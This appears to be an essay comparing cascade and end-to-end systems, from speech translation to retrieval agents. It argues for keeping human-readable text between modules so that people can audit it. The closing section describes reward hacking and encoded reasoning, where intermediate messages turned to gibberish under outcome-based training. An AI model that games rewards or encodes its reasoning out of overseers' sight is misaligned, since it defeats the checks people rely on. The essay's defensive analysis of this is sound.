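Researchers in speech translation have compared modular and end-to-end systems for years. A modular system, or cascade, transcribes the speech and then passes the transcript to a separate translation model. An end-to-end system goes straight from speech to translated text (*MCAT*, 2025). Its main attraction is that a transcription error can't spoil the translation. According to *Hearing to Translate* (2025), early work suggested that end-to-end systems could match or beat cascades, but recent evidence is more mixed.

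Cascades have held up well in languages with plenty of data. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) found that its end-to-end models still trailed a cascade in English-to-German translation, and noted that every entry in the offline track of a 2024 competition was a cascade. In Tibetan, by contrast, the end-to-end model in *Ti-Audio* (2026) beat the cascades. Each of a cascade's two modules can learn from its own large dataset, but this advantage probably shrinks when a language has little data of either kind.

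Errors accumulate in longer chains. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), a cascade of three models scored 0.646 for translation quality on one test, while an end-to-end model scored 0.838. But when the researchers scored the spoken output, a cascade of two models came first. The systems used different underlying models, so the number of stages may not be the only reason for the gap.

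A transcript also loses the speaker's tone of voice, a useful detail that has no agreed label. Removing the transcript doesn't necessarily recover it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared end-to-end speech models with cascades built on the same language model, and found that one end-to-end model was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade. The end-to-end models retained information about tone but failed to use it, which suggests that their training objective was the bottleneck. The paper concludes that an explicit cascade may be the better choice for tasks where the words are enough.

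These comparisons show that separately trained modules can stay competitive for years, even when developers are free to abandon them. They can't measure what a cascade would gain from joint training, because they remove the readable text altogether.

### Pressure to remove a boundary

Ought predicted pressure toward end-to-end training, and it is already visible in *SoK* (2026). This survey of retrieval agents describes frozen executors as a source of failures and joint training as the remedy. A company that keeps a boundary may fall a few points behind on a public benchmark. The benchmark won't show the boundary's benefit, because it scores answers and not whether people can understand the text passed between modules.

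The pressure is weaker where a boundary makes training cheaper or easier, as in two cases that didn't need a safety argument. The main agent in Kimi K2.5, a large commercial model, was trained with frozen subagents. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) describes training a planner on how completely it uses its tools instead of on the final answer.

Before removing a boundary, a developer should measure how much capability is lost by keeping it. This requires training the system with and without the boundary on the same data and compute, and checking that the separately trained modules have learned their own tasks. The developer should then score both versions on a measure that neither was trained on. The comparisons in JADE and s3 suggest that much of an apparent loss can disappear under these conditions.

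One could also argue that a system needs a boundary only where the outcome measure is unreliable. If a question has a known answer and responses are scored correctly against it, E is close to zero and any gain from joint training is a real improvement. If the score comes from users' ratings or from tests the model wrote itself, a boundary may lower the reward but improve the work.

This argument is sound for reward hacking but too narrow for encoded reasoning. In the translation game, the score was reliable and the German improved, yet the English messages became gibberish. A better rule is to keep a boundary wherever people rely on the text to check something that the outcome score doesn't measure. Developers can then use outcomes to train a module that writes search queries nobody reads, but they should not do so for one that writes summaries a bank has to audit for discrimination, however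 accurate the final decisions are.
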